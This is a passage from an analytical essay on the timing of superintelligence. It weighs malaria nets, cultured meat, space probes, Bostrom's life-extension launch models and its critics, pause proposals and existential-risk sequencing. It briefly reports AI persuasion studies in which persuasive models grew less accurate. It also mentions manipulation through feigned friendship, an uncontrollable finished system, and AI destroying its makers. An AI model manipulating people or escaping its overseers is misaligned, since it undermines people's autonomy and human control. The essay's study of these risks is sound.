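Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work makes up a third of the American economy and that σ is 0.3, so infinitely good AI raises output by less than a fifth. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) cites a 50 per cent gain from another of Jones's papers, which is what the formula gives when σ is 0.5. Kording and Marinescu use nearly the same mathematics as Jones and Tonetti, but with very different inputs. Their τ makes intelligence four-fifths of the economy, so their ceiling of 11.2 also appears in the table.

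The table assumes that the share of automated tasks is fixed. Jones and Tonetti also model a share that grows as new ideas improve machines and better machines help produce ideas. If machines keep improving at the rate they have in American business generally, incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent above their previous trend. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth reaches almost 10 per cent a year by 2040, and incomes in their model become infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person.

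These numbers are not settled. The paper is marked preliminary, and Agrawal and colleagues quote figures for the slow case that differ from those in the March 2026 version. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. Another model, *GATE* (2025), leaves out rules against automating certain jobs, though a country could have robots that can drive, nurse and teach and still forbid them to do so.

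### Why the poor might miss out

If output did explode, the people who owned the machines would receive the income first. In Jones and Tonetti's scenario of full automation, owners of capital eventually receive all of it. Long before then, workers could earn less even while the economy boomed. For example, if output rose tenfold while wages fell from 60 per cent of output to 3 per cent, workers as a group would earn half as much as before.

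Kording and Marinescu find that the more easily AI services can replace physical goods and personal care, the more automation raises total output, but the lower wages are once AI does all the intelligence work. The assumptions that raise output most can therefore be the worst for people who have only their labour to sell. Wages might later recover as AI keeps growing, and a reader of Kording's essay adds that people could be better off on lower wages if prices fell faster than wages. But cheap software would help a farmer in Malawi less than cheap fertiliser, and making and delivering fertiliser takes gas, factories and lorries.

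Poor countries face the further problem that foreigners would own most of the machines. South Korea and China grew rich partly by selling goods made with cheap labour, and robots could make that impossible before other countries have done the same. Amodei acknowledges this difficulty for countries that have not yet industrialised. A government can tax robot owners within its borders and share out the money, but no government can do this worldwide.

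The world already produces enough to end extreme poverty. The World Bank counts roughly 800 million people living on less than $3 a day. Giving each of them $3 a day would cost about $880 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. If output grew tenfold, the same transfer would cost less than 0.1 per cent, and rich countries might find it easier to be generous. But many have recently been cutting aid, even though they are much richer than they were in 1990.

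An aligned superintelligence could help by designing cheap ways to deliver cash, detecting theft or advising a finance ministry, though the ministry would have to accept the advice. Amodei wants AI to respect poor countries' self-determination, and doubts that governments will or should hand over their economic policy. A government that depends on bribes also has little reason to install an AI that would expose the bribery.

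### The price of waiting for malaria

Malaria is a useful test because people already have ways to prevent and treat it, and the harm from delay can be measured in deaths. The World Health Organization's *World Malaria Report 2025* estimates that the disease killed about 610,000 people in 2024, or nearly 1,700 a day. allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* reports 282 million cases that year, nine million more than in 2023, with 95 per cent of the deaths in Africa. The Democratic Republic of Congo recorded 29,938 malaria deaths in 2025 (Boechat, 2026, *DRC records nearly 30,000 malaria deaths in 2025*).

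Some countries have cut the malaria toll quickly without any new discovery. Malawi's reported cases fell by a quarter between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, from 2.4 million to 1.8 million. allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026) quotes the head of the national programme, who partly credits the distribution of insecticide-treated nets. In Burkina Faso, reported deaths fell by 44 per cent in a year, from about 3,500 to just under 2,000. allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026), which carries a statement from a charity that works there, also claims that deaths among children under five fell by almost 60 per cent, but its own figures, from over 2,200 to about 1,300, show a fall of around 40 per cent. These results are encouraging but imprecise, because weather can affect one-year changes and official counts miss many people who die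 at home.

Money is one of the limits. Kenya's health minister says the country needs 17.7 billion shillings a year for its malaria strategy and has 2.66 billion, according to KBC's *Progress against malaria*. That leaves 85 per cent of the strategy unfunded, although confirmed cases had fallen by 34 per cent since 2023.

Suppose that superintelligence is ten years away and needs another five to get rid of malaria. At the present rate, about 9 million people would die of the disease in those fifteen years. Direct work could not save all of them, but if better-funded programmes prevented a quarter of the deaths, they would save about 2.3 million people who would die if we waited for AI. Five years is also an optimistic estimate for getting rid of malaria, because Amodei thinks that 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, perhaps half of its health benefits will have reached the poorest countries.

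A bed net lasts roughly three years, so AI can make it redundant only by ending malaria within that time. If that happened after eighteen months, the net would still have provided half its protection. Someone deciding whether to buy nets this year therefore hardly needs an opinion about superintelligence. A twenty-year plan to develop a new drug is much more likely to become redundant, because AI might produce a better drug before the first one is ready.

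By a rough estimate, a donor would save about a hundred times as many people from malaria by buying bed nets as by funding AI in the hope that superintelligence would end the disease sooner. If nets save a life for about every $5,000, which is close to estimates by the charity evaluator GiveWell, a billion dollars would save about 200,000 people. To save as many through AI, the same sum would have to bring the end of malaria forward by about four months. AI companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so if progress were proportional to spending, an extra billion would gain roughly a day. On these assumptions, the strong claim fails when malaria is considered alone. But a day's gain would bring forward other goods too, so the comparison doesn't settle what a donor with wider aims should do.

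AI may still end malaria. Amodei mentions vaccines that work after a single dose, which would be much easier to distribute, and gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a mosquito population and could wipe it out. He likes gene drives because they need only one or a few central actions, whereas other methods involve treating millions of people. But those actions need government permission, and in August 2025 Burkina Faso's government ordered the research group Target Malaria to stop its work there on genetically modified mosquitoes. The country has made its recent progress against malaria by other means.

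### Factory farming

People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year. Most are chickens, and most are raised on factory farms. People who explain how AI would end factory farming usually point to cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells in steel tanks. If AI made cultured meat just as good as ordinary meat and much cheaper, livestock farms would go out of business.

After an invention of this kind, someone would still have to build the plants, regulators would have to allow the product, shops would have to stock it and people would have to want it. If each step had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, all four would succeed only 41 per cent of the time. In practice the chances are linked, since a very low price would help persuade both shops and customers.

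Cost is still an obstacle to cultured meat. The first cultured burger, in 2013, cost about $330,000. In *Scale-up economics for cultured meat* (2021), the engineer David Humbird calculated that even a very large factory would produce cells for about $37 a kilogram, not counting the cost of turning them into food. Pasitka and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Nature Food* that a product made half from cultured chicken and half from plants could cost about $14 a kilogram. Some of them had ties to Believer Meats, a company that built a large factory in North Carolina. US regulators cleared its chicken in 2025, but the company ran short of money and closed that December.

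Singapore allowed the sale of cultured meat in 2020, and the United States did in 2023. Italy then banned it, Florida followed in 2024, and by the end of 2025 seven American states had permanent or temporary bans. These governments acted when hardly anyone could buy the product. A cheaper version would threaten more farmers and could provoke more bans.

Optimists can reply, with good reason, that plants could be built quickly. AI might design a far more efficient process straight away, sparing companies years of gradual improvement. A proven design would reduce the risk for investors, and an economy enriched by AI would have plenty of capital. Companies could then build hundreds of plants at once, perhaps within a couple of years. If so, most of the remaining delay would come from customers and legislators.

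Greater wealth might lead people to buy eggs and meat from well-kept animals, or to pay for others to do so. But most people in rich countries can already afford higher-welfare eggs than they buy, and countries have usually eaten more meat as they got richer. Cheaper alternatives may matter more than greater wealth. If cultured chicken cost a tenth as much as ordinary chicken, habits and even moral attitudes could change quickly, since people find it easier to condemn a practice they no longer depend on. There is little evidence about how customers would behave at such a price.

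Malaria parasites resist drugs by evolving, whereas meat companies can hire lobbyists and will have AI too. They could use it to breed faster-growing birds, run sheds with fewer workers, find customers and draft laws against their competitors. These changes would make ordinary meat cheaper or better protected, and the price that cultured meat has to beat would keep falling.

An aligned AI might not help farmed animals. If it serves the preferences people now show when they shop, it will help supply cheap meat, and factory farming could expand greatly under an AI that does exactly what its users want. The welfare of chickens would then depend more on who decides whose preferences count than on how capable the AI is. Whether such an AI could discover what people owe to animals is a separate question about moral knowledge.

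Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that AI will end factory farming whatever animal advocates do. A campaign whose benefits would all come after that point keeps only 30 per cent of its value, so advocates may do better to work on AI safety. Campaigns with earlier benefits lose much less. A meat chicken lives for about six weeks, so a rule that gives chickens more space helps about eight flocks a year in every shed it covers. A law against an especially cruel form of automated farming becomes more valuable if AI is about to make that form profitable, and it is easier to pass before an industry depends on the practice.

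### Persuasion and consent

If the remaining obstacle is that people don't agree, a superintelligence might persuade them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI was already more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

This makes it harder to argue that attitudes will stay slow to change when everything else speeds up. But it doesn't show that AI could end factory farming through persuasion. Donating once is easier than changing what one eats every day, and a law needs support that lasts past the next election. Meat producers could use the same systems. If both sides' systems were equally persuasive, the side that could pay to reach more people would have the advantage, and meat companies have much more money than animal charities.

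Even if the advocates won, it would matter how they changed people's behavior. A woman who watches accurate footage of a chicken shed and changes her diet has learned something and acted on it. If an AI instead worked out from her messages that she was lonely and made its friendship depend on her giving up chicken, her agreement would show very little about what she thinks of chicken farming.

One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether the AI could have led her to the opposite view just as easily. If people are as likely to agree to a bad policy as to a good one, their agreement is no evidence that the policy is good. Consent is also meant to leave people in charge of their own lives, and it fails to do that if whether they agree depends only on which side ran the AI.

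An earlier experiment, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), suggests that the worry is practical. It tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A developer who trains an AI only to persuade people may therefore get one that misleads them, even without intending to.

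Advocates could object that this standard is too strict. Meat companies have shown happy cows in their advertisements for decades, so present eating habits are hardly the result of calm reflection. The animals never agreed to anything, and someone who thinks their suffering is a great wrong may care more about ending it than about how customers change their minds. Legislators also don't need the consent of everyone who profits from a cruel practice before they ban it. But they do need a majority that could have voted the other way, and if a method can produce a majority for anything, there is no reason to respect the majorities it produces.

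Honest persuasion by AI would still be faster than today's campaigning. The AI could answer each person's questions in their own language, show them the evidence and find recipes they like. But people would need time to check what it told them, hear the other side and vote, and an AI that cared about their consent would have to wait for them.

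## Settling space and extending present lives: what an earlier arrival is worth

Caged hens and people with malaria lose something every day that help is late, so sooner is better for them. But if the faster route could also kill everyone, how much of that risk is worth taking depends on who gains from the time saved. Settling other galaxies sooner would do almost nothing for anyone alive today, because the journeys would last millions of years. If treatments that greatly extend life came sooner, they would matter most to people who would otherwise have died before getting them.

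### Sending probes to other galaxies

*Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, describes how a civilisation might settle other galaxies. Robots would first take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The first collectors would power the building of later ones, so the swarm would grow exponentially and the job would take about 31 years. The swarm would then launch probes at other galaxies. Each probe that arrived would build copies of itself from local material and send them to other stars, so one probe could settle a whole galaxy. Launching probes at every galaxy within reach would use about as much energy as the Sun gives off in six hours.

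The number of galaxies within reach depends on the speed of the probes, because the universe is expanding and a slow probe never catches up with a distant galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that probes could reach 116 million galaxies at 50 per cent of the speed of light, 762 million at 80 per cent and 4.1 billion at 99 per cent.

Their plan relies on advanced automation, which might come without superintelligence. Nobody yet knows how to build a machine that copies itself from raw rock, or a brake that works at such speeds, but a superintelligence could probably solve both problems much sooner than people would. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light-years away, so the flight would still take at least 2.5 million years. If superintelligence brought the launch forward by a thousand years, settlers would reach Andromeda only about 0.04 per cent sooner. Almost all of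 the time is travel, so *f*, the share of the time that intelligence cannot shorten, is close to 1.

Greater intelligence can make probes faster. Going from 80 to 99 per cent of the speed of light multiplies the number of reachable galaxies by more than five, while delay loses very few by comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that even a signal sent today at light speed could only ever reach galaxies now within about 16.5 billion light-years. That radius shrinks by roughly one light-year for each year of delay. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of galaxies lost each year is about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Waiting a million years for a much faster probe would therefore be worthwhile, provided the civilisation survived the wait.

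### Ships that overtake each other

Andrew Kennedy studied the same choice for a trip to a nearby star in *Interstellar Travel* (2006). If ships keep getting faster, a crew that leaves early may find that later crews have overtaken it and settled the destination first. His "wait calculation" finds the best time to leave. In a simple version, today's ship would need *T* years for the journey and ships get faster at a rate *g*. A crew that leaves after *t* years arrives after

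*t* + *T*e^(−*gt*)

years. The earliest arrival comes from leaving when the journey time has fallen to 1/*g*. If *T* is 10,000 years and ships get 1 per cent faster each year, the crew should leave in about 460 years, when the journey takes 100, and arrive 560 years from now. A crew that left today would then still have more than 9,400 years to go. A crew that waited 700 years would have a journey of only nine, but would arrive about 150 years later than the crew that left at the best moment.

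The speed of light limits how long it can be worth waiting for a faster ship. A ship travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light reaches a star six light-years away in just over six years, and no later design can shorten the trip by more than about three weeks.

The strong claim is unusually well supported here. At the speed of Voyager 1, about 17 kilometres a second, the same star is roughly 100,000 years away. If superintelligence arrives in 50 years and takes another 50 to build a ship that travels at half the speed of light, the ship makes the trip in 12 years and arrives 112 years from now. A starship launched today would be wasted because it helps nobody on the way, whereas a bed net protects a child tonight. But the formula assumes that ships improve whether or not anyone works on them. If everyone waits for someone else to do the research, the rate of improvement, *g*, falls to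 zero.

### One percentage point and ten million years

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated what a delay in settling space would cost. Stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses it, so every year before settlement wastes energy that could have supported people. He took 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and imagined a computer powered by each star, performing 10⁴² operations a second. If a human mind needs 10¹⁷ operations a second, the number of minds that could live at once is

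10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If each of them lives for a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounded up to 10²⁹. He also gave a figure for biological people, with ten billion around each star, which makes 10²³ people at once and about 30 trillion lives lost per second.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even with numbers like these. If galaxies can support life for a billion years, starting ten million years late loses 1 per cent of the total. An existential catastrophe loses all of it, so one extra percentage point of existential risk also loses 1 per cent in expectation. Galaxies should last for several billion years, so he wrote that removing one percentage point of risk would be worth a delay of "over 10 million years". Counting galaxies gives a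 similar answer. If we lose one part in 5.5 billion of those within reach each year, losing 1 per cent takes about 55 million years.

The number of lives lost per second of delay does not affect this comparison. If each star could support a thousand times as many people, delay and catastrophe would each lose a thousand times as many lives, so the length of delay worth accepting for a given reduction in risk would stay the same. The conclusion does depend on an impersonal view, which also counts people whose existence depends on our choices. It also assumes that the delay lowers the risk and that nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime.

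*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, says the case for treating AI differently from housing or medical policy rests on Bostrom's essay. A commenter on a later Bostrom paper explains why some people dislike the essay. If 10²³ possible people all count, the eight billion who exist count for almost nothing by comparison, and he finds any morality with that result "ghastly". But someone could give each future person only a millionth of a present person's weight and still care greatly about extinction, because 10²³ future people would together still count for more than everyone alive.

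### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Twenty-three years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead took a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. In his models, that means people alive today. Because about 170,000 people already die every day, he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with otherwise fatal heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do.

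His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. A constant yearly risk *m* gives a life expectancy of 1/*m*, which here is about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

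(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so *x* can be as high as 97 per cent. If success brought only 60 years instead of 1,400, the same calculation gives 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

The general condition also allows for a change in how good life is:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If life became both longer and twice as good, the limits would rise to 98.6 and 67 per cent.

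A large enough prize makes almost any risk look worth taking if the alternative is never building superintelligence. The limits also assume that life extension works as soon as superintelligence arrives, although drug trials alone could take years. Bostrom writes that the 97 per cent figure shows only when life expectancy goes up, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading.

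### How long to wait

A patient might also postpone the operation until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls as safety research advances, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). If the risk falls by a tenth each year, *r* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. Expected remaining years of life are then

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

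The first term is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best waiting time:

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If this is zero or less, the best choice in the model is to launch at once. Otherwise, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). The starting risk affects only how long that takes.

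| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which the model launches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years in the top right corner. A reader spotted the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction.)

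When safety research is very fast, the risk is soon low and a short wait is enough. If research is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. The longest waits make sense at intermediate speeds, and only if the starting risk is high. But a short wait can leave a great deal of risk. Someone who starts with a 20 per cent risk and waits eight months still launches with a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone.

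The model also exaggerates the near-term loss from waiting, which is much of the reason its wait is so short. A constant risk of 1/40 means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, or about 205 million of today's 8.2 billion. At 170,000 deaths a day, the actual number is about 62 million, or 0.76 per cent. The average person has about 40 years left, but most of the deaths come towards the end of that time. Using 0.76 per cent in the formula lengthens the wait from eight months to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, because today's population will die faster as it ages, but even at 1 per cent a year the wait is more than eight years.

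### Discounting and a late pause

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. If they discount the future by 3 per cent a year, 40 expected years count as about 18, and 1,400 count as 33. The highest acceptable risk in the launch-or-never model then falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. Discounting can also lengthen the recommended wait. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the recommendation changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years. The prospect of a better life after success favours an earlier launch, since impatient people want that life sooner.

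Bostrom also allows for people who would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, by making each extra year worth a little less than the one before. When he combines this with 3 per cent discounting and a life twice as good after success, a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting 1.1 years and launching while the risk is still about 18 per cent.

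His practical advice comes from a more detailed model, in which safety research speeds up once the finished system exists. Researchers, who until then can study only weaker systems, can test the real one under restrictions and use it to help with their work. He expects rapid progress at first, then slower progress as the easier problems run out. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. Risk then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent for another year, and slowly from then on.

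If launching today would carry a 20 per cent risk, the best pause in the model is about nine months once the system is ready in five years. The launch then comes after 5.8 years, with a risk of about 9.4 per cent. If people could skip the five years, the best strategy would be to build the system now and pause for 1.3 years, launching at a risk of about 10.5 per cent. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It saves four and a half years and adds about one percentage point of risk. By the reckoning in *Astronomical Waste*, avoiding that percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

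He adds that a fixed launch date is less useful than a rule that responds to evidence. In a version with safety tests, the launch comes early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. The rule helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

### Do people care only about their own lifespans?

Commenters on the forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued at length about its choice of a person-affecting view. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that even existing people want more than long and pleasant lives. They want their children to do well and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Another commenter, habryka, called the view "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for public decisions. He argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have staked humanity's survival on tiny chances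 of becoming immortal.

Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the view as correct all things considered, but that it deserves study because it may form part of a more plausible one. He also argued that governments spend much more on their current citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. habryka accepted that, but answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive dies happy. This seems right, and it means we can learn little from the models about what most existing people would choose.

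One reader reran the model for people who care a little about later generations, enough to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the wait before launch grew from 8 months to 11 years. Their life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent.

A different objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that *x* could also stand for the share of people killed. Launching with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone then scores the same as certainly killing 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. The commenter argued that most people would find the second option monstrous, and that the first is worse because it might leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom answered that going out and killing people may differ morally from letting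 technology advance, even when the numbers match, and that some people also object to such unequal outcomes. His answer explains why the second option is so repugnant, but the first would still carry a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone.

Other commenters noted that the models include no outcome worse than death, such as a small group using an aligned AI to dominate everyone else permanently. Someone who thinks such an outcome is likely has less reason to hurry, no matter how much AI could extend lives.

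### Longer lives without superintelligence

The surgery comparison assumes that the patient has no other treatment. DaystarEld, another commenter, objected that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates the chance that ordinary biotechnology will extend life in the next 20 to 40 years. For a healthy 30-year-old, that chance could matter more than anything else in the model.

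Let *k* be the chance that people alive today would reach a life expectancy of 1,400 years without superintelligence. Never launching is then worth 1,400*k* + 40(1 − *k*) years instead of 40. If *k* is 20 per cent, the limit on *x* falls from 97 to 78 per cent, and if *k* is 50 per cent, it falls to 49 per cent. Nobody knows *k*, but the 97 per cent figure comes from setting it to zero.

Bostrom says that an effective treatment for ageing could make the best launch date considerably later, even before the treatment arrives, if people could see it coming. In one scenario with a starting risk of 50 per cent, a fall in ordinary mortality to the level of healthy 20-year-olds lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a lower discount rate, the best pause becomes 14.9 years. Without giving a probability, he told critics that AI short of superintelligence might speed up progress on longevity,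 which has been slow so far.

Several readers also suggested cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. If it works, dying before superintelligence arrives may not be permanent, so waiting does less harm. Bostrom thinks there is "at least a somewhat decent chance" that current methods already preserve enough of the brain, but notes that hardly anyone signs up.

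### Consent and the case for a ban

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon asks the patient first, but a company that launched superintelligence would be operating on everyone, including people who had refused. Häggström thinks requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a permanent ban, so he asks for at least a solid majority of the world's population. He also suspects a "motte-and-bailey", where readers come away with a case for hurrying but Bostrom can always say he only explored one assumption.

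Bostrom's paper states that it supports no particular policy on its own, though the slogan about the harbour sounds like advice. In the forum discussion, he said that working out the trade-offs can help whoever ends up deciding, just as it helps a patient. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't address Häggström's point about who may act on it.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on developing advanced AI because they think anything like present methods would almost certainly lead to catastrophe. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He also notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and perhaps with help from genetically enhanced researchers.

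Yudkowsky and Soares's estimates would lead to a similar policy in Bostrom's model. With a starting risk of 99 per cent and no safety progress, the best policy is never to launch. If the risk fell by 1 per cent a year, it would be best to wait about 35 years, and if it fell by 10 per cent a year, about 16. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast safety research can progress. Bostrom's late pause depends on researchers being able to study a finished superintelligence without losing control of it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that methods of control have to work the first time they are used on a machine able to kill everyone, since nobody would be left to correct a failure. If they are right, the finished system would already be dangerous during the pause, and it would be a mistake to reach that stage quickly.

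### The dispute over pace in 2026

Häggström feared that Bostrom's paper would encourage Amodei to press ahead, but Amodei has since argued publicly for going slower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he called for gaining "an extra year or two". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match it. The Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed at the end of the month never to "stifle" AI.

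Delaying superintelligence by two years would lead to about 124 million deaths among people alive today at the present death rate, if it would otherwise have saved them all. Suppose the risk that superintelligence kills everyone starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. After two years it is 16.2 per cent, and the 3.8-point reduction saves about 310 million lives in expectation. The delay is then clearly worthwhile, even on a person-affecting view. At the same rate of progress, it stops being worthwhile for people alive today when the starting risk is below about 8 per cent.

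Someone who also counts future generations should accept the delay even when the risk from AI is much lower. On that view, the main drawback of waiting is that something else might end human history first. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder, in which the best time to launch is when the yearly percentage improvement in safety equals the yearly risk from everything else.

The timing and form of a slowdown matter as well as its length. Bostrom warns that an early pause could use up people's patience before a pause would do the most good. A ban with an exemption for national security could move the work to the military, and a ban in only some countries could leave it to the least cooperative ones. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, progress afterwards could be dangerously sudden. Some of his critics reply, correctly, that these are badly designed pauses, but any real pause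 could turn out to be badly designed too.

He is most favourable to a pause in which a leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at only a few months, so the year or two that Amodei wants would require competitors to slow down too.

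## Protection against other existential risks

While people wait for safer AI, a nuclear war or an engineered plague could destroy humanity, and a superintelligence might have prevented it. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom uses this danger to argue about the order in which technologies should arrive. His example is advanced nanotechnology, machines that build things molecule by molecule and could produce terrible new weapons. If superintelligence is possible, he thinks someone will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face its dangers either way. If it comes first and turns out well, it can help people survive nanotechnology, but if nanotechnology comes first, people face it without that help and then face superintelligence too.

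Suppose that superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity, and that nanotechnology has a 10 per cent chance if people face it alone but a 1 per cent chance if a superintelligence helps them. The chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.99, or 79.2 per cent, if superintelligence comes first, and 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, if nanotechnology does. The 0.8 appears in both products, so superintelligence should come first whether the risk from AI is 2 per cent or 60 per cent. Even someone very afraid of AI could accept the argument, as long as she thinks that AI is coming anyway and will be equally dangerous whenever it comes.

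The answer can change if either of those conditions fails, or if AI makes nanotechnology more dangerous:

| Assumption | Total risk if people aim for superintelligence first | Total risk if nanotechnology comes first |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 20.8% | 28% |
| Waiting cuts the risk from AI to 10% | 20.8% | 19% |
| Superintelligence helps attackers more, so nanotechnology's risk rises to 15% | 32% | 28% |
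| Half the time, weaker AI brings nanotechnology before superintelligence arrives | 24.4% | 28% |

In this example, waiting is safer if it cuts the risk from AI to below 12 per cent, assuming nanotechnology arrives during the wait. If the chance that it arrives then is only 30 per cent, cutting the risk from AI to just under 18 per cent is enough.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) considered that superintelligence would speed up nanotechnology, and expected this to help by shortening the dangerous period between the first self-replicating weapons and adequate defences. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, replies that this is "not obvious at all", because AI would make things worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. A separate problem, described in the table's last row, is that the research leading to superintelligence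 first produces weaker systems, which could help people build the other weapon before there is a superintelligence to defend against it.

### Risks that grow with time

An asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because it has an extra year to do so. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* calls this a state risk, which accumulates for as long as humanity stays in the same situation. A transition risk, or step risk, comes from moving to a new situation, such as a world with superintelligence, and doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. Bostrom seems to have introduced the distinction and used it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

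Under a constant yearly risk *h*, the chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, concludes from this kind of curve that people should reduce ongoing risks early. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to 4.9 per cent over 50 years and 9.5 per cent over a century, so removing it in the first decade avoids most of that risk.

Building superintelligence sooner shortens the time in which other existential risks can accumulate, but it does not by itself make the transition to superintelligence safer. In July 2026 the nonprofit AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 to give the world time to prepare, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Suppose this meant a ten-year delay, and that an aligned superintelligence would end all other existential risks. If those risks total 0.1 per cent a year, the delay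 is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk from AI from 20 per cent to about 19 per cent, but if they total 1 per cent a year, it has to cut the risk from AI to about 11.5 per cent.

In 2003, Bostrom advised building superintelligence, carefully, as soon as possible. He later came to think that the accumulating risks were fairly small. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his book, reports that he judged the danger of remaining in the present situation low compared with that of the transition to AI. He therefore thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad, at least on an impersonal view, because it would bring machine intelligence sooner.

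The guide also includes an objection from a reader, Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of other civilisations, so at least one step between a lifeless star and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely hard. If that step lies ahead of us, something usually destroys civilisations at about our stage. It probably isn't an AI that takes over and expands through space, because astronomers would see the AI instead. On this argument, we should worry more about other dangers, including ones nobody has thought of.

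Commenters pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers without colonising anything. They also noted that the known risks don't look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, which suggests that the hard step is behind us, perhaps at the origin of life. The absence of visible alien civilisations is therefore weak evidence for hurrying to build superintelligent AI.

### When faster progress is safer

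Economists have asked a similar question about technology in general. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) points out that halting technological development is safe only if no dangerous technology exists yet. If a country already has nuclear weapons, stopping all research leaves it with those weapons and no better way to prevent their use.

In their simplest model, the yearly risk δ depends only on the level of technology *A*. Total risk is then

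*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) / (d*A*/d*t*) d*A*,

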